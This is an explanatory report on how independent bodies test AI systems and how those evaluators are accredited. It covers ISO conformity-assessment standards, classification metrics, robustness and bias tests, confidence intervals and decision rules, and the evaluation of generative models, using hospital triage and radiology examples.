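# Third-party evaluation of AI systems: who tests, what is tested and how evaluators are accredited

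## Who counts as an independent evaluator and what accreditation means

Third-party evaluation of an AI system is the assessment of that system by a person or organisation that neither built it nor has an interest in using it. An AI system here means a trained model together with the software, data and procedures people use to deploy it. The evaluator may measure how well the system does its job, examine how its maker developed it, or check it against a law or technical standard. The results go to people who cannot easily assess the system themselves, such as buyers, regulators and patients. Laboratories and inspection companies evaluated boilers and electrical goods in this way long before anyone sold a machine-learning product, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

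Suppose a hospital is considering buying a program that flags chest CT scans that seem to show a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, so that a radiologist looks at those first. The hospital has three reports on the program, one from the vendor, one from its own staff, who ran the program on old scans, and one from a laboratory with no stake in the sale. ISO/IEC 17000, the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary for the field, distinguishes these three kinds of assessment (ISO, 2020). An assessment is first-party if the provider of the product carries it out, second-party if the assessor has a user's interest in the product, and third-party if the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

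*Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues, 2025) reports how London hospital staff tested a program made by the Israeli company Aidoc on the scans of 5,042 patients at Guy's and St Thomas' NHS Foundation Trust. The program flagged 93. Two radiologists re-read those 93 and a random 107 that it had not flagged, without knowing its results, and a third settled their disagreements. They confirmed 81 of the flags, including 11 embolisms missing from the original clinical reports, and found three embolisms that the program had missed. The paper describes the work as part of a potential procurement exercise, which in ISO's terms makes it a second-party evaluation, the kind done by a buyer, even though the title uses the word "independent" and the hospital did not build the software.

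A buyer has good reason to be strict and can test on its own scanners and patients. This matters because results vary: in the London study, the program's specificity, the share of clot-free scans that it correctly passed, differed slightly but measurably between two scanner models. Its sensitivity, the share of embolisms that it caught, was 96.4%, against 82.5% to 95.5% in three earlier studies of the same software. The London figure is on the high side because it counts every scan that nobody re-read as clear. Three of the 106 usable re-read negatives held an embolism. At that rate, the roughly 4,800 scans that were not re-read would contain well over a hundred more, and the sensitivity would fall below 40%. That estimate rests on only three cases and implies more embolisms than comparable studies have found, so the true sensitivity probably lies somewhere between the two figures. According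 to the paper, re-reading stopped at 200 scans because radiologists were scarce and there was no funding for the work.

An outside laboratory may have more of both. The American Heart Association, with the company Dandelion Health, evaluates cardiology and stroke algorithms for their developers. It accepts algorithms both before and after the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH25*. But an outside laboratory often lacks the hospital's own data. When the Coalition for Health AI, an American industry group, approved its first outside validators, they could not test a product on a given hospital's scans, and a hospital that wanted such a test had to arrange it locally, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*. A buyer with a third-party report therefore still needs to do its own testing. For many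 products, the buyer has little published evidence to start from. A survey of 100 commercial radiology products, cited in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, found peer-reviewed evidence of clinical efficacy for only 36.

### Where the line between the parties falls

An evaluator can be outside the company and still not be a third party. If a vendor hires a consultant and controls the consultant's work, ISO counts the result as first-party. It also counts investors in a product as first parties, which matters in an industry where money and staff circulate among a small number of firms. ISO gives consumer organisations and consumer-protection regulators as examples of second parties because they represent users, although people would ordinarily call both independent.

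Academic writers on AI often define independence more loosely. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, require only that the assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include another department of the same company, as well as the London radiologists.

ISO also distinguishes independence from impartiality. Independence is freedom from another's control or authority. Impartiality is objectivity about the outcome, which ISO explains as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. A laboratory that takes no orders from the vendor may be independent but not impartial enough if it wants the vendor's business again next year. A laboratory that the vendor pays may still qualify as a third party, provided the vendor does not control it.

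### Testing, inspection, audit and certification

Conformity assessment is the general name for showing that something does or does not meet stated requirements. It covers several activities, and the hospital's program could go through all of them.

Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure, such as running a radiology program on 5,000 scans and counting its misses. Inspection examines an item to decide whether it meets requirements, and allows professional judgement where those requirements are general. An inspector might check the program's installation in a radiology department to see whether its alerts reach a screen that staff monitor. Auditing gathers information and compares it with criteria fixed beforehand. An auditor might ask the vendor for the record of who approved the last software update.

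Audits are needed as well as tests because nobody can test software exhaustively. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, says this is why notified bodies, the assessors that EU states designate under product law, used to expect makers of medical software to submit their whole quality system for assessment. The assessors reasoned that checks on the finished product gave too little assurance of its safety, so they also had to look at how the maker wrote the software and monitored it after sale.

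Certification is a third party's formal statement, made at the end of an evaluation, that the requirements are met. ISO calls the same statement a declaration when a vendor makes it about its own product, and has no term for it when it comes from the buyer. A certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee, and it covers only the characteristics within its scope. Keeping it valid requires repeated assessment, called surveillance, which is demanding for a program that its maker keeps updating.

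AI researchers use some of these words differently. For Kim and colleagues, an audit concerns a system's outcomes, mostly comes after deployment and is punitive, while "assurance" covers both process and outcomes throughout the system's life and aims at improvement. ISO makes no such division, and an auditor under its definition may examine a management system, process, product or service. "Validation" causes more confusion. Machine-learning engineers validate a model by checking it on held-back data during development. In ISO's vocabulary, validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible, and verification confirms that a claim about past events or results is true. An evaluator using ISO's terms would verify the vendor's statement that its program caught 96% of embolisms in last year's trial and validate its promise that the program will shorten waiting times here.

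### From the system up to the international bodies

Accreditation concerns the evaluator, while all of these activities concern the program, its installation or its vendor. ISO defines accreditation as a third party's attestation that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent in carrying out specific activities. Most industrial countries have an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, DAkkS in Germany or NATA in Australia. The standard used for accreditation depends on the kind of evaluator. The first five rows below come from a list published by Cofrac, the French accreditation body.

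| Link in the chain | Its task in the hospital's case | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | Measures the program's misses and false alarms | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Inspection body | Examines the installation in the radiology department | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Product certification body | Certifies that the program meets product requirements | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Management-system certification body | Certifies the way the vendor runs its development and controls | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
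| Validation and verification body | Confirms the vendor's claims about past results or future use | ISO/IEC 17029 |
| Accreditation body | Assesses the laboratories, inspectors and certifiers | ISO/IEC 17011 |

These standards predate most AI products and apply to products as different as cement and software. The laboratory standard, last revised in 2017 (ISO, 2017), applies to laboratories of any size, so a firm of three people can seek accreditation. According to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, ISO published a new edition of the inspection standard on 27 March 2026 with stronger requirements on impartiality and independence, and accredited inspection bodies have three years to adopt it.

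AI-specific rules add a further layer. CEN-CENELEC describes the whole arrangement in five levels, from the accreditation body to the AI system. The general standards in the table sit between the two, with more specialised standards closer to the system. For example, ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for bodies that certify a company's management of AI against ISO/IEC 42001.

Accreditation bodies vouch for one another. Assessors from abroad evaluate each body against ISO/IEC 17011, and a body that passes can sign an agreement under which the signatories treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. A British laboratory's report should then count in Japan without a second round of assessment.

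Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran these agreements for testing, calibration and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran them for certification, validation and verification. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), a single body registered in New Zealand, replaced both on 1 January 2026, according to its announcement, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026). It runs one recognition agreement instead of two, and six regional groups still support the peer evaluations. Accreditations issued under the old agreements still count, and the ILAC and IAF marks remain valid during the transition, so a hospital will see them on reports for some time. The members of ILAC and IAF endorsed the merger in 2019, and Global ACI had 159 members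 by October 2025, according to its *A short History of the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*.

The accreditation bodies at the top of the chain evaluate one another, and no higher authority oversees them. The system is supported to varying degrees by governments and by market acceptance of the results.

### What accreditation checks

Assessors from the accreditation body check whether the laboratory's staff are competent, whether its methods are sound, whether someone else could trace how it reached a result from its records, and whether commercial or other pressure could influence its results. They assess the laboratory for a stated scope, which readers of the certificate should look at first. Accreditation to test the electrical safety of CT scanners is not evidence that a laboratory can evaluate software that reads the scans.

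Accreditation also does not establish the quality of any AI system. An accredited laboratory may find that a program is useless, and its accreditation is then a reason to believe the finding. Accreditation bodies sometimes blur this distinction when they describe their own work. NATA's *Building Trust in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) correctly describes verifying the competence of organisations that assess AI systems as part of what accreditation contributes, but it also calls accreditation "uniquely positioned" to provide confidence that AI systems are accurate, reliable and ethical. Accreditation can provide that confidence only indirectly, and only if the accredited evaluator has asked the right questions about the system.

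Another difficulty is that assessors can judge competence only against a settled idea of how the work should be done. Kim and colleagues describe standardised training and accreditation for AI auditors as still nascent. APAC (2026), the accreditation cooperation for Asia and the Pacific, lists an AI entry among its scopes, but that entry is for certifying AI management systems, meaning how an organisation governs its AI. Such accreditation would not show the hospital whether a laboratory can count missed embolisms properly.

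### The kinds of evaluator

Some evaluators of AI systems work inside this chain, and many do not. The main kinds are these:

- Testing and inspection companies, which assess products of every sort for a fee and have added AI to their range.
- Public laboratories, such as the publicly funded one for health AI that UMass Chan Medical School presents in *For Companies*.
- Audit firms, which bring the habits of financial accounting to a company's records and controls.
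- Specialist model evaluators, small organisations that probe the most capable general-purpose models.
- Government institutes, which test models for the state and may count as second parties where they act for users.
- Academics, who choose their own questions and publish their methods, often with little access to the inside of a system.
- Journalists, who usually test from the outside and without the developer's consent.

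A hospital would give different kinds of third-party evaluation very different weight, and so do governments. Governments disagree about whether to test a system's performance in one intended use, its behavior across many uses, or the management of the company behind it. They also disagree about who may test. Admitting only accredited or state-approved bodies excludes academics and journalists, but admitting everyone leaves readers to sort the good reports from the bad. Payment is contentious because the vendor usually has the most reason to pay for a report and the most to lose from an unfavorable one. Someone must also check the evaluators, whether a group of accreditation bodies, a ministry, or customers who remember which reports turned out to be wrong.

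## What evaluators test: function, performance, quality and compliance

Evaluators test AI systems for function, performance, quality and compliance, and a result for one does not establish the others. Function is whether the system does what its specification lists. Performance is how well and how fast it does so, and under what load. Quality covers robustness, reliability, bias, transparency, usability and security, which together determine whether good results last and whether people can safely rely on them. Compliance is whether the system meets the requirements of a particular law or contract.

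Suppose the hospital with the embolism program also wants a software triage tool that reads nurses' notes on patients arriving in the emergency department and marks the urgent cases. The tool and its figures are invented.

| Object | Question about the triage tool | Usual method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Does it give every adult patient a priority and show it to the nurse? | Test cases taken from the specification | A list of requirements, each with a pass or a fail |
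| Performance | What share of urgent patients does it find, and how quickly on a busy night? | Runs on labelled cases, load tests | Error rates with their uncertainty, response times |
| Quality | Does it still work on misspelt notes, for very old patients, or under attack? | Altered inputs, comparisons of subgroups, user trials, security tests | Drops in performance, gaps between groups, known weaknesses |
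| Compliance | Does it meet medical-device law and the hospital's contract? | Review of documents and test results against each clause | A clause-by-clause record |

The Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), France's national measurement laboratory, sells all four kinds of work. It is a public body under the economy ministry that also earns money from clients, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2025*. It has evaluated AI since 2008 and reports more than 1,500 evaluations of products including voice assistants, video surveillance and medical devices. Clients can order a performance or robustness test, a check of their training and test data, a security audit, or a review of their documents against the AI Act, the European Union's AI law. The market for this work is still small. A state inspection published on Vie publique, a French government information site, found in September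 2025 that LNE's AI research was lively but commercial returns were slow.

### Function

Function tests on ordinary software produce a list of defects to repair, such as an error in how a payroll program adds up salaries. But a machine-learning system gives some wrong answers even when it works as intended, so a single wrong answer is little evidence of a defect.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a quality model for AI systems in ISO/IEC 25059. A quality model lists properties that evaluators can check one at a time. According to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary on a software-architecture site, this one adds six sub-characteristics to the model for software in general. It also redefines functional correctness, because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances".

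An evaluator therefore uses test cases to check whether the tool gives every adult a priority, passes children on to a nurse, and puts its alerts on the right screen, since each of these functions is either present or absent. To assess whether the priorities are right, the evaluator has to measure how often they are right across many patients.

When there is no list of right answers, evaluators can use substitutes described in TS 25058 (ISO/IEC, 2024), the guidance that goes with the quality model. It is a technical specification, a grade below a full international standard. A panel of experts can review the outputs of a system that replaces expert judgement, and an older system can serve as a benchmark for its replacement. Evaluators can also use metamorphic testing, which relies on known relations between inputs and outputs. For example, adding a sentence about the patient's shoes should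 not change the priority, and raising the recorded heart rate from 90 to 150 should not lower it. The evaluator can check both without knowing how urgent the patient's case really was.

A system can also meet its specification and still be useless because the specification was wrong. A tool that correctly ranked patients by their likely length of stay would be of little help in triage. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a report from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, uses "verification" for checking a system against its specification and "validation" for checking it against the user's needs. The report also applies these terms to data, where verification means checking that the data are correct and validation means checking that they are the right data to use. Software engineers generally use the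 terms this way, but ISO/IEC 17000 uses them differently.

Neither of the two ISO documents sets pass marks. TS 25058 is written for developers who evaluate their own products. It leaves measurements and thresholds open because they depend on the system, so two laboratories can follow it and run quite different tests. According to ISO/IEC, a second edition of TS 25058 will contain a set of quality measures, but in June 2026 it was only an early working draft. The quality model dates from June 2023, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 25059* (2024) is the same text, adopted as a European standard. ISO/IEC recorded that ISO members had finished voting on a draft second edition of the model by June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2026) gives July 2027 as the planned publication date in Europe.

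### Performance

Machine-learning engineers use "performance" to mean how often a model is right, but in ISO/IEC 25059 that property is called "functional correctness", and "performance efficiency" means speed, resource use and capacity. The hospital needs to know both, and a vendor's brochure may well give only one.

ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) sets out the standard formulas for measuring performance in classification, the sorting of items into classes. The formulas start from four counts. Suppose a laboratory runs a triage tool on 2,000 notes, of which 400 describe urgent patients. The tool finds 388 of them (true positives, TP) and misses 12 (false negatives, FN). Of the 1,600 other patients, it wrongly marks 240 as urgent (false positives, FP) and correctly marks 1,360 as not urgent (true negatives, TN).

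| Measure | Formula | Triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, or sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 388 / 400 = 97% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 1,360 / 1,600 = 85% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 388 / 628 = 61.8% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 1,748 / 2,000 = 87.4% |
| F1 score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 776 / 1,028 = 75.5% |

Vendors like to quote accuracy, but it is often the least useful figure. A program that marked nobody as urgent would be right about 1,600 of the 2,000 patients, an accuracy of 80%, but would miss every emergency. Precision depends on how common urgent cases are. In this test set, one patient in five is urgent. In a department where only one in twenty is, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 25%, so three alerts in four would be false. Laboratories often add urgent cases to a test set to have enough of them, which makes precision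 higher than it would be on the ward.

Most classifiers produce a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which a patient counts as urgent. A lower cut-off finds more urgent patients but raises more false alarms. Evaluators show this trade-off with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every cut-off. According to ISO/IEC, the precision-recall curve suits cases where one class is rare. ISO/IEC TS 25058 advises developers to settle the final cut-off with the users. If a laboratory tests the tool at one cut-off and the hospital runs it at another, the recall and false-alarm rates the laboratory measured will not reliably apply to the hospital's use.

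Speed and load need their own tests. TS 4213 lists latency (the wait for one answer), throughput (answers per unit of time) and energy consumption. ISO/IEC recommend timing the system in its production environment and checking for data that arrive too late and for conflicts, such as a system retraining on the same machines that serve its users. A triage tool that answers in one second on the vendor's server may take a minute on the hospital's when thirty ambulances have come in and the laboratory results are late.

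Robots are harder to test, and LNE has three platforms for them. The first is a full simulation that can run several million variations of the robot's surroundings, but it tests only the algorithm, not the robot's control loop or data-processing time. The second places the real robot in front of a 300-degree screen, so the limits of its onboard computer and battery affect the results. The third is a physical environment with rough ground, door handles, valves and a climate chamber.

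A full standard will soon replace TS 4213. ISO/IEC registered the draft on 29 May 2026 and say its scope has been extended to cover regression (predicting a number), clustering and recommendation as well as classification.

### Quality

The triage tool's 97% might hold only for tidy notes. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance when conditions change, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers it for neural networks, the type of model behind most current AI. The first part (ISO/IEC, 2021) surveys the methods for assessing it. The second (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods, with which evaluators try to prove mathematically that a network has a given property, such as that no input change below a certain size alters its output. They may find a proof, a counterexample or neither.

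The third part covers statistical methods. It was still a draft in June 2026, although ISO/IEC listed the voting as closed. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) distinguishes changes inside the system's intended domain from changes outside it. For a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany, a bad microphone is inside the domain and an Austrian speaker is outside it. Testing the recogniser with Austrian speakers does not oblige the maker to support Austrian German, but users will want to know how well it works for them.

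In the simplest statistical test, the evaluator runs the same procedure on normal and altered inputs and measures the drop in performance. If the triage tool finds 97% of urgent patients from clean notes and 93% after the evaluator swaps random letters, the drop is four percentage points, and the tool fails if the limit is three. The draft requires evaluators to set and justify that limit before the test. Another method counts how many individual answers change when the evaluator adds a typing error, and it needs no labelled cases. Evaluators should test each disturbance alone and then in realistic combinations, since a note may be both misspelt and cut short.

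Because these methods work on samples, they can find failures across a wide range of inputs but cannot guarantee that none remain. A formal proof can give that guarantee within its limits. Some of the newer techniques in the draft, such as measuring the curvature of a network's outputs, are only for comparing models, and the draft warns against using them to judge a single model.

To test for bias, evaluators have to compare a system's outcomes across groups of people. Confirming that the developer removed race from the data isn't enough. Adel and colleagues give the example of software that predicts reoffending, where models can infer race with high precision from other details, mainly a person's neighbourhood and address.

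Methods for testing transparency and usability are less settled. According to the same report, two clinicians may read one explanation of a diagnosis and disagree about whether it is acceptable. A laboratory can time nurses as they use the triage tool, count how often they override it, and ask whether they understood why it marked a patient as urgent. But the results depend a good deal on which nurses took part, and there is no agreed score. Security is more closely related to robustness, because one form of attack makes tiny changes to an input to push the model into a wrong answer. Security auditors also look for ordinary weaknesses in the surrounding software.

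### Compliance

A compliance check starts from the wording of a rule. The evaluator breaks the rule into separate requirements and decides which need a test and which need a document or an interview. Much of the evidence may come from the tests already described. Compliance is difficult to check because laws seldom contain numbers. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and someone has to decide what is appropriate for triage before a laboratory can test for it. Contracts can be more exact, and the hospital can specify 95% in its own.

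New York City took another course with its law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144. The city prescribed a calculation and no pass mark. Employers who use such a tool must have an independent auditor compute an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two, and must publish the results:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the group selected most often

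Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 male applicants (30%) and 36 of 160 female applicants (22.5%). The impact ratio is 22.5 / 30 = 0.75 for women and 1 for men. If the tool only scores applicants, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The ratio measures disparate impact, the disproportionate harm that a system does to one group. Adel and colleagues call it the most common metric for this kind of bias.

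As a rule of thumb, US federal employment guidelines treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would fall below that threshold but would still comply with the city's law once the employer had published the audit and told applicants about the tool. The ratio is also unstable in small samples. If three more women among the 160 had been selected, it would have risen to 0.81. A very small group with a high selection rate by chance can become the benchmark for every other group, although the city's rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

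### A laboratory job from start to finish

LNE's work for Median Technologies, a French cancer-imaging company, is typical of such jobs. The company's program, eyonis LCS, locates nodules on lung scans and estimates how likely each is to be malignant. LNE's *Nos clients témoignent*, a customer testimonial from April 2026, describes two jobs. In the first, LNE read the company's documents on the program's design, development and evaluation, spent a day with the teams, and reported on how mature the processes were. In the second, LNE wrote an evaluation plan for each of the program's four functions, stating the task, inputs and outputs, metrics and protocol. It then tested the two most critical functions and got results similar to the company's own.

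The testimonial is advertising and omits the results and the origin of the scans, but it gives a fair picture of what a maker buys. A European programme that subsidises tests for smaller companies supported both jobs. The client also thanks LNE for advice on preparing for certification, so part of the work was closer to consulting than to testing.

The laboratory would first specify what it is testing: version 3.2 of the triage tool, at a stated cut-off, for adults in emergency departments, using notes that nurses type in English. The intended purpose determines which patients belong in the test. The version number matters because the next update may behave differently.

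TS 42119-2, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in November 2025, applies the general standards for software testing to AI and bases the test plan on risk. Testers list what could go wrong, rate each item by likelihood and severity, and choose tests to match. In triage, a missed heart attack is far worse than a false alarm, so most of the effort goes into testing recall. The document also adds two levels to the usual sequence of software tests, one for data quality and one for the model by itself, normally before testers join the parts together. Part 3 of the series covers simulating a system's behaviour or proving it mathematically. ISO/IEC (2025) put a final draft of part 3 to the vote and sent it back to the committee in October 2025, and ISO/IEC (2026) followed with a second final draft. Part 7, on red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, has been an ISO/IEC project since April 2025.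 Part 8, on systems that generate text, was a working draft.

The plan should also set the number of cases, the subgroups, the statistical formulas and the rule for passing, so that nobody can choose them after seeing the results.

Test data are usually the hardest part. TS 4213 forbids any overlap between test cases and training cases, but even separate cases can leak information. ISO/IEC give the example of a model that tells native from non-native Spanish speakers. If recordings of one person appear in both sets, the model can score well by recognising the voice. For the triage tool, the laboratory would have to keep all of a patient's visits in the same set. A model can also learn from differences in how the data were collected. If every picture of a cat is sharp and every picture of a dog is blurred, it can learn to detect blur. Similarly, if all the urgent notes came from one hospital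 with its own template, the triage tool could learn to recognise the template.

A third party has an advantage here, because it can collect notes from hospitals that have no dealings with the developer and keep them secret. It then needs clinicians, preferably two or more working separately, to judge which patients were really urgent. It also needs to measure how far they agree, using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Laboratories also tailor the data to the client. agrifoodTEF's *Evaluation of AI solutions performance based on testing datasets* describes an LNE service for farming and food in which the dataset, procedure and metrics depend on the customer's needs. This makes the test more relevant, but a buyer can't easily compare two products that LNE has tested in different ways.

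Nobody changes the tool during the run. The laboratory prepares every note in the same way, records the hardware and software, and stores each output so that someone else can recompute the figures. It then gets the counts from those outputs and calculates a recall of 97% from them.

### Uncertainty and the decision rule

Another 400 urgent patients would have given a slightly different figure. Evaluators express this with a confidence interval, and for a share close to 0% or 100% a good choice is the one that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

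(p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.97 and n = 400, the interval runs from 94.8% to 98.3%. Over many repeated tests, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

The hospital requires the tool to find at least 95% of urgent cases. Whether 388 out of 400 is enough depends on the decision rule, which states how uncertainty counts in a pass or a fail. If only the observed share matters, the tool passes with 97%. If the lower end of the interval must reach 95%, the tool narrowly fails, since finding just one more case would have raised the lower end to 95.1%. The result also depends on the formula used for the interval. The simpler one in many textbooks, p ± z √( p(1 − p)/n ), gives 95.3% to 98.7%, so the tool would pass the stricter rule too. However,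 that formula tends to set the lower end too high when results are near 100%.

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory that declares a pass or a fail to document its decision rule and to take account of the risk of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. The lenient rule puts more of that risk on patients, and the strict rule puts more of it on the vendor. With 400 urgent cases, a tool whose true detection rate is 94% would pass the lenient rule nearly a quarter of the time. The strict rule would pass a tool with a true rate of exactly 95% only about one time in fifty, but it would also fail a tool with a true rate of 97% more often than not. A vendor confident in its product can pay for a larger test. With 500 urgent cases, a tool that found 485, again 97%, would pass the strict rule. For triage, where a miss can be fatal, the strict rule seems easier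 to defend.

A good overall result can hide poor performance in a subgroup. Suppose 60 of the 400 urgent patients spoke through an interpreter, and the tool found 54 of them, or 90%, with a Wilson interval of about 80% to 95%. For everyone else it found 334 of 340, or 98%. If the requirement applies to each subgroup, the tool fails under either rule. The size of the problem is less certain, because the interval runs from a serious defect to a just acceptable result. By Fisher's exact test, one of several that TS 4213 lists for such comparisons, chance alone would produce a gap this large against the subgroup only about four times in a thousand. That is strong evidence if the plan named this subgroup in advance, but weaker if the evaluator looked at twenty subgroups and reported the worst. In that case, the gap would no longer be significant after the Bonferroni correction, which divides the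 usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons.

A small test group gives weak evidence even when the tool makes no errors. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three: after zero errors in n cases, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. A perfect score on 60 patients is therefore consistent with a miss rate of up to about 5%, which only just supports the requirement. The Wilson interval is a little stricter because it is two-sided, and it puts the lower bound on the detection rate at 94%. Under the strict rule, which requires this bound to reach 95%, the tool would need at least 73 patients and no misses to pass.

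All of these figures account only for sampling error. They assume that the 400 patients are a random sample of those the tool will assess and that the clinicians labelled them correctly. If the clinicians reviewed one of the 12 misses and decided that the patient was not urgent, the tool would have found 388 of 399 and would pass the strict rule. Delaborde, in slides from LNE, notes that people often regard AI evaluation as empirical and subjective, with uncontrolled uncertainties accumulating, and asks what the units of measurement should be and how anyone could calibrate a simulated test bench. Nobody has quantified those uncertainties for the triage test, and a second laboratory using notes from other hospitals might reach a different verdict.

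The laboratory should therefore report the version and the cut-off, where and when the notes were written, who labelled them and how often the labellers disagreed, the decision rule, and the subgroups that were too small to judge. It should also list what it did not test. If the report covers only typed English notes on adults, the hospital has no evidence yet about children, dictated notes or version 3.3.

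## How the evaluation of generative models differs

The laboratory could test the triage tool because the hospital had defined the tool's job, clinicians could say which patients were urgent, and the tool always gave the same note the same priority. Suppose the hospital is also considering two products that each fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Both are based on large language models, which generate text in response to written instructions, or prompts. One is a general-purpose chatbot that staff could use for anything from drafting letters to planning research. The other summarises colonoscopy reports and recommends when each patient should return for the next examination.

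The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says that recent policy proposals on third-party assessment cover systems ranging from simple ones with well-defined uses to complex ones with many possible uses and harms. Tests for simple systems differ in nearly every respect from tests for complex ones.

| | Triage tool | General-purpose model | Report summariser built on such a model |
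|---|---|---|---|
| Object tested | One version at one cut-off | The model, with or without its maker's safeguards | The model with its instructions, filters and document search |
| Specification | A closed list of functions | Open, since nobody can list every use | An intended purpose, with loose terms such as "complete" |
| Right answer | Urgent or not urgent | Known for some tasks only | Known for key facts, with many acceptable wordings |
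| Range of inputs | Nurses' notes on adults | Anything a user can type or upload | Colonoscopy reports, good and bad |
| Variation between runs | Usually none | Often large | Smaller, but present |
| Scorer | A count against clinicians' labels | Programs, experts or another model | Programs for the facts, experts or another model for the text |
| Harms considered | Missed emergencies, false alarms, unequal errors | Also misuse, such as cyberattacks, and deception by the model | Wrong facts, wrong advice, leaked records |
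| Access needed | Permission to run it on test notes | From ordinary use to versions without safeguards | The finished application, preferably with its intermediate steps |
| How long a result holds | Until the next version or a change in patients | Until the maker changes the model or someone connects it to new tools | Until anyone changes the model, instructions, filters or documents |

Singapore has separate software for testing generative models and for testing classification and regression models. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the state body for the country's digital industries, first released AI Verify, a toolkit for common classification and regression models. It "cannot test Generative AI/LLMs", according to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*. A second toolkit, Project Moonshot, followed in 2024 for generative models. However, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing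 LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide, notes that AI Verify's bias tests also work on applications built on language models.

### Scoring answers in free text

A program can mark multiple-choice answers by looking for an exact match. Prose is harder, because two correct sentences may have few words in common. For long answers, IMDA suggests breaking the text into separate claims and counting them:

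precision = correct claims in the output / all claims in the output

completeness = correct claims in the output / all claims in the expected answer

Suppose a specialist's summary of a colonoscopy contains 12 facts. The hospital's summariser makes ten claims, nine of which match the specialist's, so its precision is 90% and its completeness 75%. Both figures treat every fact as equally important. But if one of the three missing facts is the number of polyps, which helps determine when the patient should return, the summary may be useless however good the rest is. The *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) by the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, gives the same example and advises testers to have a specialist approve the definition of each metric.

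Often there is no expected answer to compare the output with, but the evaluator can check whether the output is grounded, meaning that it agrees with a source document. Some grounding metrics require the source to support every claim, while others require only that the source does not contradict any claim. If a summary of a medical report says that the patient does not smoke, and the report never mentions smoking, the claim fails the stricter test but passes the looser one. A fully grounded answer can still be wrong, for example if the source is an out-of-date hospital guideline.

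Specialists cannot read tens of thousands of answers, so evaluators often use another language model as a judge. IMDA warns that a judge may give different marks on different runs, prefer longer answers, and have the same weaknesses as the model under test. Its mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the safe ones. The reported failure rate will be 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. If specialists mark a random sample of the same answers, the evaluator can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and correct the figure, as epidemiologists do with imperfect screening tests:

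true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, that gives 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%. But a small error in the specificity changes the result a lot, so the specialists' sample has to be large. If the specificity estimated from that sample were 94% instead of 95%, the result would fall to 0.8%.

### Repeated runs and rare failures

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. IMDA recommends several runs and a look at the average, best and worst scores. Repetition shows how steady a model is, but it adds less statistical weight than the number of answers suggests. If a laboratory puts 200 questions to a chatbot five times each, the five answers to any one question will tend to be right or wrong together. For n questions, k runs and a correlation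 of ρ between answers to the same question, the effective number of independent answers is

nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.8, the 1,000 answers are worth about 238. The laboratory would learn more from new questions.

A test would need a great many prompts to find rare failures. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. By the rule of three, a chatbot that fails on none of 200 prompts may still fail on up to 1.5% of prompts of that kind. For plainly illegal output, IMDA sets the threshold at zero failures but acknowledges that an application that passes may still produce such output in unusual cases.

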